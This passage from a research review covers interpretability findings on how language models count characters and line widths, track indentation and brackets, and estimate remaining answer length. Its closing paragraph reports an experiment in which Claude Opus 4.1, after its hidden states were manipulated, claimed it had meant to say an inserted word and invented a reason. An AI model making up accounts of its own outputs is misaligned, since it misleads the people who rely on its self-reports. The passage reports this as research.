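To get both prompts right, the model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and predict the next word before deciding whether to write it.

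The prompt only narrows the line limit to between 49 and 52 characters, because its first line has 49 characters and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53. "Aluminum" would just fit if the limit were 51 or 52. Haiku gave the line break a probability of 79%, which seems about right given that uncertainty.

For most of their tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, usually by the third line.

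### Counting from the last line break

Each token's hidden state already reflects the token's length when it enters the first layer. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count for the current line.

Because attention alone loses the total, the heads use the last line break as a reference point. Near the start of a line, a head puts all its attention on the line break. Further along, it moves its attention to the most recent tokens. The share of attention left on the line break gives a rough idea of how many tokens the line contains, and the lengths of the recent tokens refine the estimate. One head in the first layer works roughly like this:

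| What the head attends to | Count that its output favours |
| --- | --- |
| Only the line break (about the first four tokens) | 5 to 20 characters |
| Only recent tokens, of average length | About 40 |
| Only recent tokens, mostly short | 10 to 35 |
| Only recent tokens, mostly long | More than 40 |

Other heads make the switch earlier or later in the line. The summed outputs of five first-layer heads account for 93% of the variation in the true count. Eleven heads from the first two layers account for 97%, partly because the second-layer heads can build on the first layer's estimate.

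So the model estimates the character count by multiplying a rough number of tokens by an average length, then correcting the result. A transformer could count words with a similar shortcut, which would be imprecise in the same way. Probes that read the count after the second layer are typically off by about 5 characters, more than enough to misjudge whether "aluminum" fits on the line. The estimate becomes more accurate in the next layers.

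### Why a curve works better than a number line

The model does not store the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe explains 98.5% of the count's variation.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a winding curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of the variation between them. Ten features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, one active feature covered roughly 35 to 55 characters and another roughly 45 to 65. The relative activity of neighbouring features gives a more exact position than either feature alone. The ranges get wider as the count rises, so the model distinguishes 10 from 15 characters better than 120 from 125.

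One advantage of a curve is that it can keep high counts distinct. On a number line with equal gaps, the point for 150 is 150 times as far from zero as the point for 1. Transformers repeatedly rescale their hidden states to a similar size, which would squeeze the high counts together. Points on a winding curve can all be about the same distance from zero and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

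A curve also lets the model compare the count with the width. An attention head compares two hidden states by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding up the products. If the count and width were each stored as a single number, a count of 42 would score 2,100 with a width of 50 and 4,200 with a width of 100. The score grows with the width, so it doesn't measure how close 42 is to 50.

Now suppose the model places both numbers on a circle of radius 1, at two degrees per character. A count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. The score is then the cosine of the angle between them:

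- for a width of 50, cos 16° = 0.96
- for a width of 100, cos 116° = −0.44

If the head first rotates every count forward by 16°, a count of 42 lines up with a width of 50 and scores 1, the maximum, as does a count of 72 with a width of 80. This head would respond most strongly whenever 8 characters remain, whatever the width. A head's learned weights can perform this rotation, but if the values lay on a number line, the weights could only stretch or shift them.

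On a plain circle, counts one character apart would be separated by 2° and have a cosine similarity of 0.9994, which would make them hard to tell apart. The extra dimensions let the curve bend more tightly, so the similarity between nearby counts falls off faster. As a side effect, counts that are moderately far apart become negatively similar, and counts further apart become slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues found the same ripples when they calculated the best way to fit many evenly spaced points into a few dimensions, so the ripples probably result from the limited number of dimensions and have no function of their own.

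### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the length of each finished line at the line break that ends it, on a curve much like the one for the count. The head therefore has to compare the count at "called" with the lengths stored at earlier line breaks.

In the hidden states, the cosine similarity between a character count and the matching line width is low, at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the two curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. When a line is nearly full, these "boundary heads" attend strongly to the earlier line break and pass on a signal that the line is about to end.

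One boundary head can't say how near. The output of one of them is almost the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The model uses about three such heads at a time, each with a different offset:

| Boundary head | Output changes most when this many characters remain |
| --- | --- |
| First | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| Second | 10 to 20 |
| Third | 5 to 15 |

Their combined output changes steadily over the whole range, so later layers can read off the number of characters remaining.

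### Does the next word fit?

The boundary heads respond the same way in both prompts, because 8 characters remain in each. The difference comes from the next word. Before the model chooses between a word and a line break, a feature for saying "aluminum" is already active. This is planning over a very short distance, like preparing "accountant" before writing "an".

Late in the model, other features combine the length of the likely next word with the space left on the line. Some are active only if the word is too long to fit, and they raise the score of the line break. Others are active when the word just fits, and they lower that score.

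The model can easily compare the two quantities because it represents them in nearly perpendicular directions. On a graph with characters remaining on the horizontal axis and characters needed on the vertical axis, the aluminum prompt is at (8, 9) and the tin prompt is at (8, 4). A straight diagonal line separates the points where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues found a flat boundary of this kind in three dimensions of the hidden states. On real text, it had an AUROC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing. Some errors came from using only three dimensions, and others occurred because Haiku expected a different word from the one in the text.

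The model also uses this information after the break. If a line ended with 8 characters to spare, the next word must have needed more than 8, or it would have gone on that line. Haiku has features for lines that ended early, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features help it predict the first word of the next line.

### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues erased the main directions of the count's curve in an early layer. The model got much worse at predicting line breaks, while its predictions of other tokens hardly changed. For comparison, they also erased the same number of random directions.

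They also changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt:

new hidden state = old hidden state − average for 42 characters + average for another count

If the new count is 20, for example, the line should seem to have 30 characters left, which is enough for "aluminum". The researchers tried a range of counts, and the model's choice between the word and the line break changed accordingly. They only had to change the six dimensions of the curve. They could also adjust the probability of a line break by changing the number of characters remaining, which takes up just two dimensions.

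This is much stronger evidence than anyone had for the LSTM's line-length cell. It shows that the count affects where the model breaks a line and little else. The substitutions all used one prompt, though, so they don't show how precisely the count controls line breaks in other texts.

### Two characters that upset the count

A good explanation of the circuit should also predict mistakes. Programmers often compare two versions of a file in a format called a diff, which marks each changed passage with "@@". Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, attend to "@@" instead in diffs. That makes sense there because the relevant text starts after the mark.

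The same behavior should make the model miscount in ordinary prose. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

Because any odd pair of characters might confuse a model, the researchers tested 180 pairs. Most made the model somewhat less likely to predict a line break, but a line break usually remained its top prediction. The few pairs that lowered the probability sharply were mostly ones that occur in program code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more attention away from earlier line breaks also tended to affect the prediction more.

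In the last and most convincing experiment of this series, the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. Inserting "@@" in a line could make the model choose the wrong one. But if the text after the "@@" was longer than the entire other line, the model correctly picked the other line. It seems to have measured the line from the "@@" onwards, a specific error that general confusion would not produce.

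### How wide is the page?

Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into one width. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives recent lines more weight. In the aluminum prompt, the longest finished line has 49 characters and the average is 48, so "aluminum" doesn't fit either way. A document with one overlong line, such as a line containing a web address, could show which method the model uses. If it uses the longest line, every later line should run long, whereas with a weighted average, line lengths should soon return to normal.

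The researchers also didn't study how the model handles documents whose width changes, words made of several tokens, or its own uncertainty about the count. It is also unclear what happens when several next words of different lengths are plausible. In principle, the model could add the probability of every word that is too long to the probability of a line break. Haiku doesn't seem to do this, since its predictions for the next word at the end of a line differed considerably from those it made when the researchers removed the line breaks from the prompt.

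The researchers first used only probes and interventions, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They found the right quantities only after examining the features. A poor probe result may therefore mean that researchers chose the wrong thing to measure.

### The same curve in open models

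Outsiders can't examine Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can look for the same mechanism in open models. In February 2026, Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky did so in T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). ("Manifold" is the mathematical term for a smooth curve or surface.) They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked whether a model's most probable token contained a line break wherever a line ended. They also trained linear probes to read the count:

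| Model | Line breaks predicted | Variation in the count explained by the best probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 36% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 74% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% across the Gemma-3 family | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 87% |

Size alone doesn't explain the results. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of the line breaks, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects the difference comes from how much text with fixed line widths each model was trained on.

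The two Pythia models show that what a probe can read may not match what a model does. The count is about equally readable in both, but the larger one predicts far more line breaks. Gemma-3-4B shows the reverse, with a fairly poor probe score in a family that does well at the task. The accuracy figures cover only the places where a line should end, so a model that broke lines too readily would get an inflated score.

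Sinii's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), an unfinished draft from January, describes its result as "contrary to the demonstration of Anthropic" but has only placeholder text where the result should be. In the finished study, the layer where the count was most readable ranged from 3 to 18 across seven models, while Haiku's count was already very clear in the first two layers. In the stronger models, three dimensions held at least 94% of the variation, whereas Haiku's curve needed six for 95%.

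These differences may come partly from the test. Every line in it was 150 characters wide, so the test can't distinguish the count from the number of characters remaining, which Haiku calculates in later layers. The same problem applies to Karpathy's line-length cell. In the stronger models, the curve made one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width in the test, so its shape may also depend on the range of counts the researchers chose.

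### Training the count instead of the output

T-Tech didn't change any hidden states, so its results don't show that open models use the count. Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). They found a helix, a corkscrew-shaped curve, around the fifth layer. Erasing the curve's three main directions raised the model's average error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while erasing three random directions had no effect.

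They then tried to improve the model by training only its internal count. The training pushed the hidden states towards a perfect helix and never rewarded the model for a correct line break. The table gives the average distance between the model's line break and the right place, for widths up to 300 characters:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error in characters |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 13.5 |
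| Trained to predict line breaks | 4.6 |
| Trained only to place counts on a perfect helix | 7.3 |
| Trained only to make a linear probe read the true count | 7.9 |
| Original, with the improved helix copied in from a trained model | 12.9 |

A better internal count therefore led to better line breaks without any training on line breaks. In the LARFT experiments on word counts, however, models that practised stating how many words a text contained hardly improved at writing to length. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a more accurate internal count may improve a model's control of length more than learning to report the count does.

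The helix shape added little, since training with an ordinary linear probe worked almost as well. More surprisingly, copying the improved helix into the original model did not reproduce most of the gain (last row), which it should have done if the helix were the reason for the improvement. Todd and colleagues conclude that the training also improved something outside the three dimensions it targeted.

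Another of their tests helps to explain this. The training and the copying both used directions found by probes, which differ slightly from the three main directions of the curve. Erasing the probes' directions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, so the model barely depended on them at these widths, even though the probes could read the count accurately along them. Someone who erased only those directions might have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use its count.

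### Brackets, indentation and tables

A model that writes code or JSON has to keep track of open brackets, indentation and columns. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Haiku for the row and column of a table, and its representations of large tables formed similar curves. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for such curves in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They trained probes on each quantity. They then took the three main directions in which the hidden states varied with that quantity and replaced their values with those from a token with a different label. These are the ranges across the three models:

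| Quantity | Best probe accuracy on new text | Accuracy lost after the replacement, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table column (0 to 8) | 98.3–99.6% | 64.8–83.1 |
| Indentation level (0 to 5) | 94.3–94.7% | 49.2–66.5 |
| Table row (0 to 14) | 74.6–82.1% | 58.3–69.0 |
| Bracket depth (0 to 10) | 52.5–57.3% | 26.4–41.5 |

Replacing three random directions lowered the probe's score by at most one point. The information about each quantity is therefore concentrated in a few directions, as it is for Haiku's character count. But the test measures only whether a probe can still read the quantity. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the model uses these directions when it writes.

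Indentation looks most like Haiku's line count. It needs two or three dimensions in the Gemma models. In Qwen3-4B, attention heads strongly rearrange it while keeping the levels in order. The heads in the Gemma models rearrange it much less, although probes read indentation equally well in all three models, so different models may handle the same quantity in different ways.

Two findings weaken Bassi and Tomar's result for brackets, which they report as a clean curve in a single dimension. In the smaller Gemma model, the average hidden states for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 stood apart. Such a representation could encode whether the text is inside any brackets without encoding how many are open. The probes also got at least 99% of their training examples right, so they had probably memorised accidental links between particular bracket characters and depths.

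A model has to use earlier text to track brackets and table columns, because a closing bracket looks the same at any depth and the line between two columns looks the same wherever it falls in the row. This makes it hard to accept Bassi and Tomar's suggestion that brackets and columns form simple curves because a model can work them out from the current token alone. How a model knows that a JSON answer still needs `]` and then `}` therefore remains unexplained. Researchers could test this by changing the depth represented in the hidden states and checking whether the model writes a different number of closing brackets.

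### The same heads for reading and writing

Gurnee and colleagues found Haiku's circuit using text that other people had written, but nothing in the circuit depends on who wrote the line. Haiku also has to count characters when it writes wrapped text itself.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found more direct evidence that the same mechanism serves both purposes. They asked Llama-3.1-70B for sentences of a given length that ended in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always produced the exact length when asked for fewer than 11 words, and at 24 words its median error was under 4.

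The model stored the requested length at the token "-word" in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the hidden state there with one from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence, the model became much more likely to write the final word early. This worked only up to layer 18, which suggested that something in that layer reads the length. They found three attention heads there whose combined output grew as the sentence approached the requested length and peaked just before the end. Each head was most active at a different distance from the end, like Haiku's boundary heads.

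Often the text doesn't state a length, and the model has to infer it. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and let it predict where a third would end. The model stored each string's length at its closing mark, much as Haiku stores a line's width at the line break. When the researchers replaced the hidden states at those marks with ones from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end sooner. In the layer-18 heads, the representation of a position in the third string was most similar to that of a stored length when the position and the length were about equal. Gurnee and colleagues found the same alignment of curves in Haiku.

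They then built a probe for "two words from the end" from the heads' output on sentences the model had written, and ran it on thousands of texts from other sources, which the model was only reading. The probe became strongly active near the end of tweets in news articles, DNA sequences, table cells and the long codes that programs use to identify files. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show the variety of uses but not how reliable the signal is.

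Haiku meets the definitions of monitoring and control that this report uses for other models, because it holds fairly accurate information about the line and that information changes what it writes. The experiments provide no evidence that Haiku treats its own text differently from everyone else's, which a stricter definition of self-monitoring might require. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that assistant models process their own answers differently in some respects. A similar test for counting would put the same wrapped passage in a user's message and in the model's own earlier answer, then compare the accuracy of the counts.

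A mistake has a different effect when Haiku is writing than when it is reading. If Haiku breaks a line too early in its own text, the count starts again from there. The short line also becomes part of the evidence about the page's width, so one early break could lead to others.

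## 2026: estimates of remaining length inside the model

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*, raised the throughput of a small chat model by 86% by predicting the length of each answer before the model wrote it. Servers process requests in batches, and a simple batch runs until its longest answer is finished. If four answers take 50, 60, 80 and 500 tokens, the server runs 500 steps for all four requests and wastes about two-thirds of that work. Grouping requests with similar predicted lengths avoids much of the waste.

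At first, Zheng and colleagues just asked models for an estimate. In one version, the model wrote its estimate and then the answer below it. In the other, they compared the estimate with an answer that the model wrote separately, without seeing any estimate. These are the average errors, in words, over 175 requests:

| Model | Answer written below the estimate | Answer written separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
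| GPT-4 | 22 | 100 |
| Claude | 37 | 63 |
| ChatGPT | 51 | 89 |
| Vicuna-7B | 123 | 122 |

Zheng and colleagues explain that GPT-4 and Claude tended to fit the length of their answers to their estimates, while the estimates had almost no effect on the answers of the small Vicuna models. GPT-4 therefore seemed to predict its answer lengths mostly because it wrote down a number and then controlled the length to match.

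Fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on 10,000 prompts cut the error of its stated length estimates by two-thirds. Dong and colleagues later found that models' stated estimates were far less accurate than those of probes. A lack of training in stating such estimates may explain part of that gap.

Estimating the remaining length from a model's hidden states is quicker than asking the model, and it doesn't affect the answer. *Don't Stop Me Now* (2024) describes a server that uses hidden states from the middle layers to update its estimate as the model writes. In *When Will the Tokens End?* (2025), Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues trained small networks to estimate the remaining length for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using answers to 1,000 prompts. The best networks were off by an average of 9 tokens for Gemma, 14 for Mistral and 25 for Llama.

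Most of Llama's answers had no more than 150 tokens, so those errors are less impressive than they sound. If every answer had 100 tokens, a predictor that always guessed 50 remaining tokens would also be off by an average of 25. A low error therefore means little without a comparison to predictions based only on the usual answer lengths.

### Two probes and a countdown

In July 2026, Merzouk and colleagues made that comparison, using linear probes instead of small networks. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on up to seven datasets. Five contain ordinary questions, from school maths to trivia. In the other two, the model counts up or down between 0 and a number given in the prompt.

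They trained two probes for each model and dataset. A prompt probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and predicts the length of the whole answer. A running probe reads the hidden state at every token of the answer and predicts how many tokens remain.

The simplest baseline always predicts the dataset's median remaining length. The other is a countdown, which starts from the prompt probe's estimate and subtracts one for each token. If the prompt probe predicts 240 tokens for an answer that has 200, the countdown is 40 too high from start to finish. The running probe can correct this error if later hidden states indicate that the answer is nearly finished.

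These are the mean absolute errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens:

| Dataset | Constant median | Countdown | Running probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 70.15 | 44.04 | 36.59 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 151.20 | 123.32 | 109.87 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.49 | 123.31 | 123.56 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 187.83 | 129.09 | 131.47 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61.09 | 60.94 | 50.05 |
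| Counting up | 117.81 | 29.80 | 34.41 |
| Counting down | 117.82 | 4.82 | 4.38 |

The running probe beat the constant median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. This is easy to do, because a token's position alone allows a rough estimate. The countdown is a better test because it also uses the position. If the probe can't beat it, an early guess and a count of tokens are enough to explain the result. The probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of the 20 combinations, came within a token of it in two, and did worse in five.

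The countdown is easier to beat, though, because it stays at zero once an answer runs past the initial estimate. If it starts at 240 and the answer is still going at token 300, it has been at zero for 60 tokens. A formula fitted to how much longer such answers usually run would do better without using anything else about the text. Some of the running probe's advantage could come from this, so such a formula would be a fairer baseline.

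In October, while building a scheduling system, Yan, Zhong and Li (2026) made a similar comparison in *LEAP* for Qwen3-8B on chat requests. Updating the estimate from new hidden states lowered the average error from 154.60 to 141.96 tokens on one dataset and from 111.92 to 103.82 on another. They trained the two predictors on slightly different targets, so some of the improvement may come from that difference. Computing the updates also made responses about 9% slower, so the system uses the countdown.

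### When the next word gives the answer away

The counting tasks show how a probe could seem to measure remaining length while detecting something simpler. In both tasks, the number in the prompt determines the length of the answer. Yet on Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt probe was off by 30 tokens before the model counted up and by only 5 before it counted down.

A likely reason is that a model asked to count down from 250 is about to write "250". The hidden state at the end of the prompt has to represent that number anyway. A model asked to count up is about to write "0", which is the same whatever the length. The difference continues during the answer. When the model counts down, the latest number is also the amount left, but when it counts up, the amount left is the target minus the latest number.

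Ordinary answers contain similar clues, such as "Therefore, the answer is", which tends to come near the end. A running probe that detects such phrases would beat the countdown, but it might do equally well on text by another writer. To test whether a model has extra information about its own answers, researchers could have a second model read the same answers, train a probe on that model's hidden states, and compare the two probes' errors.

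### How much the prompt gives away

Merzouk and colleagues tested how well simple features of the prompt predict the length of an answer. They fitted a linear formula that uses the prompt's length and the words it contains. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, the formula had an average error of 50.5 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always predicting the median and 42.3 for the prompt probe. Simple features therefore account for about half of the probe's improvement over the median. The rest could come from the model's representation of what it will write, or from features of the problem that a list of words doesn't capture, such as the number of steps it needs.

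No predictor that sees only the prompt can be perfect, because the same prompt can lead to answers of different lengths. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) finds that these lengths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with more very long answers than in a bell curve. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each GSM8K problem ten times and predicted the length of each answer from the median of the other nine. These predictions were off by an average of 34.8 tokens. The prompt probe's average error of 42.3 tokens is not much worse, although the probe had seen none of the answers.

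Those ten answers could also show whether a probe can distinguish a long answer from a short one to the same prompt after, say, 50 tokens. Earlier studies of planning did not test this, and Merzouk and colleagues used the repeated answers only to measure the spread.

They also trained two probes on wrong labels to check that the running probe wasn't just fitting noise. For the first, they shuffled the remaining lengths among the tokens within each answer, so the probe could learn an answer's average remaining length but not how it changes from token to token. Its error was 67.6 tokens. For the second, they shuffled the labels across answers, and the error was 66.5 tokens. The running probe, trained in the same run, had an error of 34.5 tokens, so most of its accuracy comes from tracking progress through an answer rather than from recognising which answers are long.

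### From one kind of text to another

A direction that represents remaining length in general should predict it on more than one kind of text. Merzouk and colleagues trained running probes on one dataset and tested them on others. A probe succeeded if it did better than always guessing the new dataset's median. Probes trained on ordinary questions succeeded in 29 of 44 tests, while those trained on counting tasks succeeded in only 2 of 28, both when a probe trained on counting up was tested on counting down.

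The researchers suggest that a probe trained on the counting tasks can rely on anything related to one number in the prompt, which doesn't help on other kinds of prompt. Ordinary questions differ more from one another, so a probe trained on them has to find a direction that works for many kinds of prompt.

The successes were often modest. A probe trained on school maths had an error of 164 tokens on MMLU-Pro, against 172 for the median. On Llama-3.1-8B, no transferred probe beat the countdown, which had the advantage of a prompt probe trained on the new dataset. A few transferred probes did beat it on the other two models. The transferred probes did better than they would have by memorising the usual lengths of their training answers, but the results don't suggest that a single direction measures remaining length accurately on every dataset.

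Yan and colleagues found the same problem across languages. They trained a linear predictor on chat requests and tested it on requests in languages other than English. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of lengths was only 0.498. After the system adjusted the predictor using the lengths of completed answers, the correlation rose to 0.820. The hidden states evidently already contained the information, but the predictor's original weights were poorly suited to extracting it.

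### The jump at "Wait"

Unlike a countdown, a probe's running estimate of the remaining length can rise if the model changes course. Merzouk and colleagues tested this at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they start to correct themselves. They used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K because Llama-3.1-8B never wrote "Wait" in 1,313 answers.

Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" 55 times. The probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at "Wait" and fell by an average of 0.7 at matched tokens in other answers. The matched tokens came at similar positions in answers where the probe was about equally inaccurate. The estimate rose at 95% of the "Waits" and 48% of the matched tokens.

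In one answer, the model had just concluded that someone was "25 years old", and the probe estimated that 7 tokens remained when there were actually 805. A few tokens later, the model wrote "Wait", and the estimate jumped from 71 to 277. The low estimate may still have reflected the hidden state accurately, because the model might have stopped there in most continuations. Sampling many continuations from just before "Wait" would show whether a low estimate was reasonable.

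The researchers acknowledge a simple possible explanation for the jump. In the training answers, "Wait" usually comes before a lot more text, so a probe can learn to add about 70 tokens whenever the hidden state shows that the current word is "Wait", even if the model has formed no new estimate. The matching doesn't rule this out, because none of the comparison tokens was "Wait".

A better test would compare only cases of "Wait" to see whether the estimate rises more before long corrections than before short ones. Researchers could also insert "Wait", as budget forcing does, into answers that need no correction and see whether the estimate still jumps. The 55 cases in this study all came from answers on which the probe was unusually inaccurate, so the jump might differ where the probe works well.

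### Longer and shorter answers on demand

Merzouk and colleagues then used the running probe's weights to steer Llama-3.1-8B. They took the part of the weights that applies to one layer and added it to the hidden states at that layer, at every token, while the model solved 1,319 GSM8K problems. Negative strengths push the hidden states towards a shorter remaining length. These are the results at layer 24:

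| Strength | Average length in tokens | Answers cut off at 1,024 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −12 | 111 | 0.0% |
| −8 | 155 | 0.0% |
| −4 | 213 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 227 | 0.5% |
| +4 | 240 | 0.7% |
| +8 | 283 | 2.1% |
| +12 | 741 | 58.0% |

As the steering strength rose from −8 to +8, the length increased smoothly from 155 to 283 tokens, and the text remained fairly probable according to the unsteered model. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were still correct. They chose layer 24 after trying three layers. At layer 16, a strength of +4 made 67% of answers run to the cut-off, and at layer 8 the same strength made answers shorter instead of longer.

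The steering experiment did not include random directions for comparison. A strong push in any direction might disrupt the model enough to make it miss its usual stopping point. That alone wouldn't explain why the opposite push shortens answers, but a random direction could, by chance, also make stopping more likely when pushed one way and less likely when pushed the other. To show that the probe's direction is special, its effect on length would need to be larger than that of many random directions.

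As with the earlier directions for brevity and for progress through the reasoning, the effect might come from a general push towards shorter or longer text rather than from a measure of how much text remains.

To prove that the model uses the estimate, researchers would need to change the signal that arises naturally during an answer. They could take two answers to the same problem, one with 50 tokens left and one with 250, and swap only the part of the hidden states that lies along the probe's direction. If the model uses that part, the nearly finished answer should run longer and the other should end early. They could also erase that part and check whether the model stops in worse places while its other predictions stay about the same. Merzouk and colleagues say their study lacks both kinds of experiment.

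Dunefsky and colleagues had more direct evidence of this kind for sentences of a requested length, because swapping the stored target length changed where Llama-3.1-70B ended the sentence. In that task, though, the model can compare its position with a target from the prompt, while in an ordinary answer it has no target and would need some expectation of what it will write.

Merzouk and colleagues' results also cover only answers that finished within 1,024 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this limit excluded less than 0.5% of the GSM8K answers but 31% to 37.5% of the OpenThoughts answers. The errors in the first table would probably be larger if the longest answers were included, and the study can't show whether a model detects that it is about to reach the limit.

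### A cost for every token

The Length Value Model is the second network that Zhang and colleagues used to guide a writing model towards a requested length. It is based on the reinforcement learning concept of value, which is the total future reward expected from a given point. Each token that the writing model has yet to write adds a small negative reward, so a longer remaining answer has a lower value.

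Costs further in the future count for less. For the Qwen2.5 models, each token costs 0.003, and each step into the future multiplies the cost by 0.997. With three tokens left, the costs are:

0.003 + 0.003 × 0.997 + 0.003 × 0.997² = 0.00897

The sum simplifies to a short formula:

value = −(1 − 0.997^(tokens remaining))

| Tokens remaining | Value |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.003 |
| 100 | −0.260 |
| 200 | −0.452 |
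| 1,000 | −0.950 |
| 1,100 | −0.963 |

The value always stays between −1 and 0, however long the answer is. This makes training easier, because a few extremely long answers can't account for most of the error, but it also makes the value less precise when many tokens remain. Going from 100 to 200 remaining tokens changes the value by 0.19, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 changes it by only 0.013. For the Qwen3 models, Zhang and colleagues used 0.9998 instead of 0.997, which spreads the values over much longer answers.

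The formula can also convert a value back into tokens, so a value of −0.5 corresponds to about 231 tokens. Zhang and colleagues prove that converting an average value this way always underestimates the average number of tokens left, unless that number is certain. For example, if an answer is equally likely to have 100 or 1,000 tokens left, the average is 550 tokens, but the average value is −0.605, which converts to about 309 tokens.

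Training needs no human labels. The researchers had a model answer prompts from maths, programming and chat datasets, then calculated the correct value at every token from the length of the finished answer. The predictor starts as a copy of a language model, and training adjusts it to output these values.

To reach an exact length, software takes the most likely next tokens from the writing model and uses the predictor to estimate the value after each one. It then picks the token whose value is closest to the value for the number of tokens still required. To shorten an answer without setting a target length, the software raises the probability of tokens after which the predictor predicts a shorter answer.

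With the second method, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 63% of GSM8K problems at an average of roughly 200 tokens. It solved about 6% when its answers were instead cut off to reach the same average length. The difference is less impressive than it looks because the comparison counted every cut-off answer as wrong, and many might have been a sentence away from the solution.

Zhang and colleagues also ran fairer comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B. In one, they told the model its token limit and then enforced it. In another, they raised or lowered the score of the end-of-sequence token by a fixed amount at every step. The table compares results at similar average lengths:

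| Test | Method | Average tokens | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Limit in the prompt | 198 | 81.0% |
| GSM8K | Length Value Model | 192 | 86.3% |
| MATH500 | Limit in the prompt | 333 | 39.7% |
| MATH500 | Length Value Model | 317 | 47.5% |
| MATH500 | Changed end-of-sequence score | 307 | 28.6% |
| MATH500 | Length Value Model | 306 | 45.6% |

Changing the end-of-sequence score directly shifts the margin that determines when a model stops, but it doesn't help the model finish its reasoning by then. The Length Value Model also affects earlier word choices, so the writing model can reach the answer with a shorter solution. This shows that the writing model could already produce short solutions, but not that it could recognise them as short.

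### What a trained predictor shows

The Length Value Model is a separate language model, with all of its weights trained to predict length. It takes the problem and the unfinished answer as input, and can learn from millions of examples that "therefore" tends to come near the end and "wait" does not. The model writing the answer may never calculate such a prediction itself. In several experiments, a predictor based on a 1.5-billion-parameter model guided a 7-billion-parameter model without using the larger model's hidden states.

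A linear probe is too simple to do much of the computation needed to estimate the remaining length. If its estimates are accurate, the model writing the text has already done most of that computation, so the information is inside the model, whether or not the model uses it.

More accurate length predictions can therefore be weaker evidence about the writing model. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, used a small network to predict length from the writing model's hidden states, giving more weight to prompt tokens where the model's next-token predictions were uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced this method for Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, its average error during writing was 219 tokens, compared with 156 for the Length Value Model, which used only the text.

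The distinction is harder to draw when a predictor reads hidden states but also does a lot of computation itself. *OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts length with a draft model, a small network that speeds up writing by proposing several tokens for the main model to check. The draft model reads hidden states from three layers of the main model. Wen and colleagues reasoned that a network trained to look a few tokens ahead should also be good at predicting the end, and the draft model did predict length better than a small network attached directly to the main model. But they trained it to predict length as well as tokens, so it may compute the estimate itself rather than read it from the main model's hidden states.

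Yan and colleagues' predictor is much simpler. It reads one hidden state at the end of the prompt, has 4,097 parameters, and is linear except for a final squaring step. In tests with three models and three datasets, it had a lower average error than every competing predictor, including one with 185 million parameters that read only the prompt. The competitors were trained on different targets, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a predictor this small couldn't have computed the length from the wording of a request, so the hidden state must already contain a good deal of information about the answer's length.

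## 2025 and 2026: whether models know what they are producing and can control it on purpose

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Opus 4.1 which word came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added a direction representing bread to the model's hidden states at the sentence's tokens. This time the model claimed it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason.

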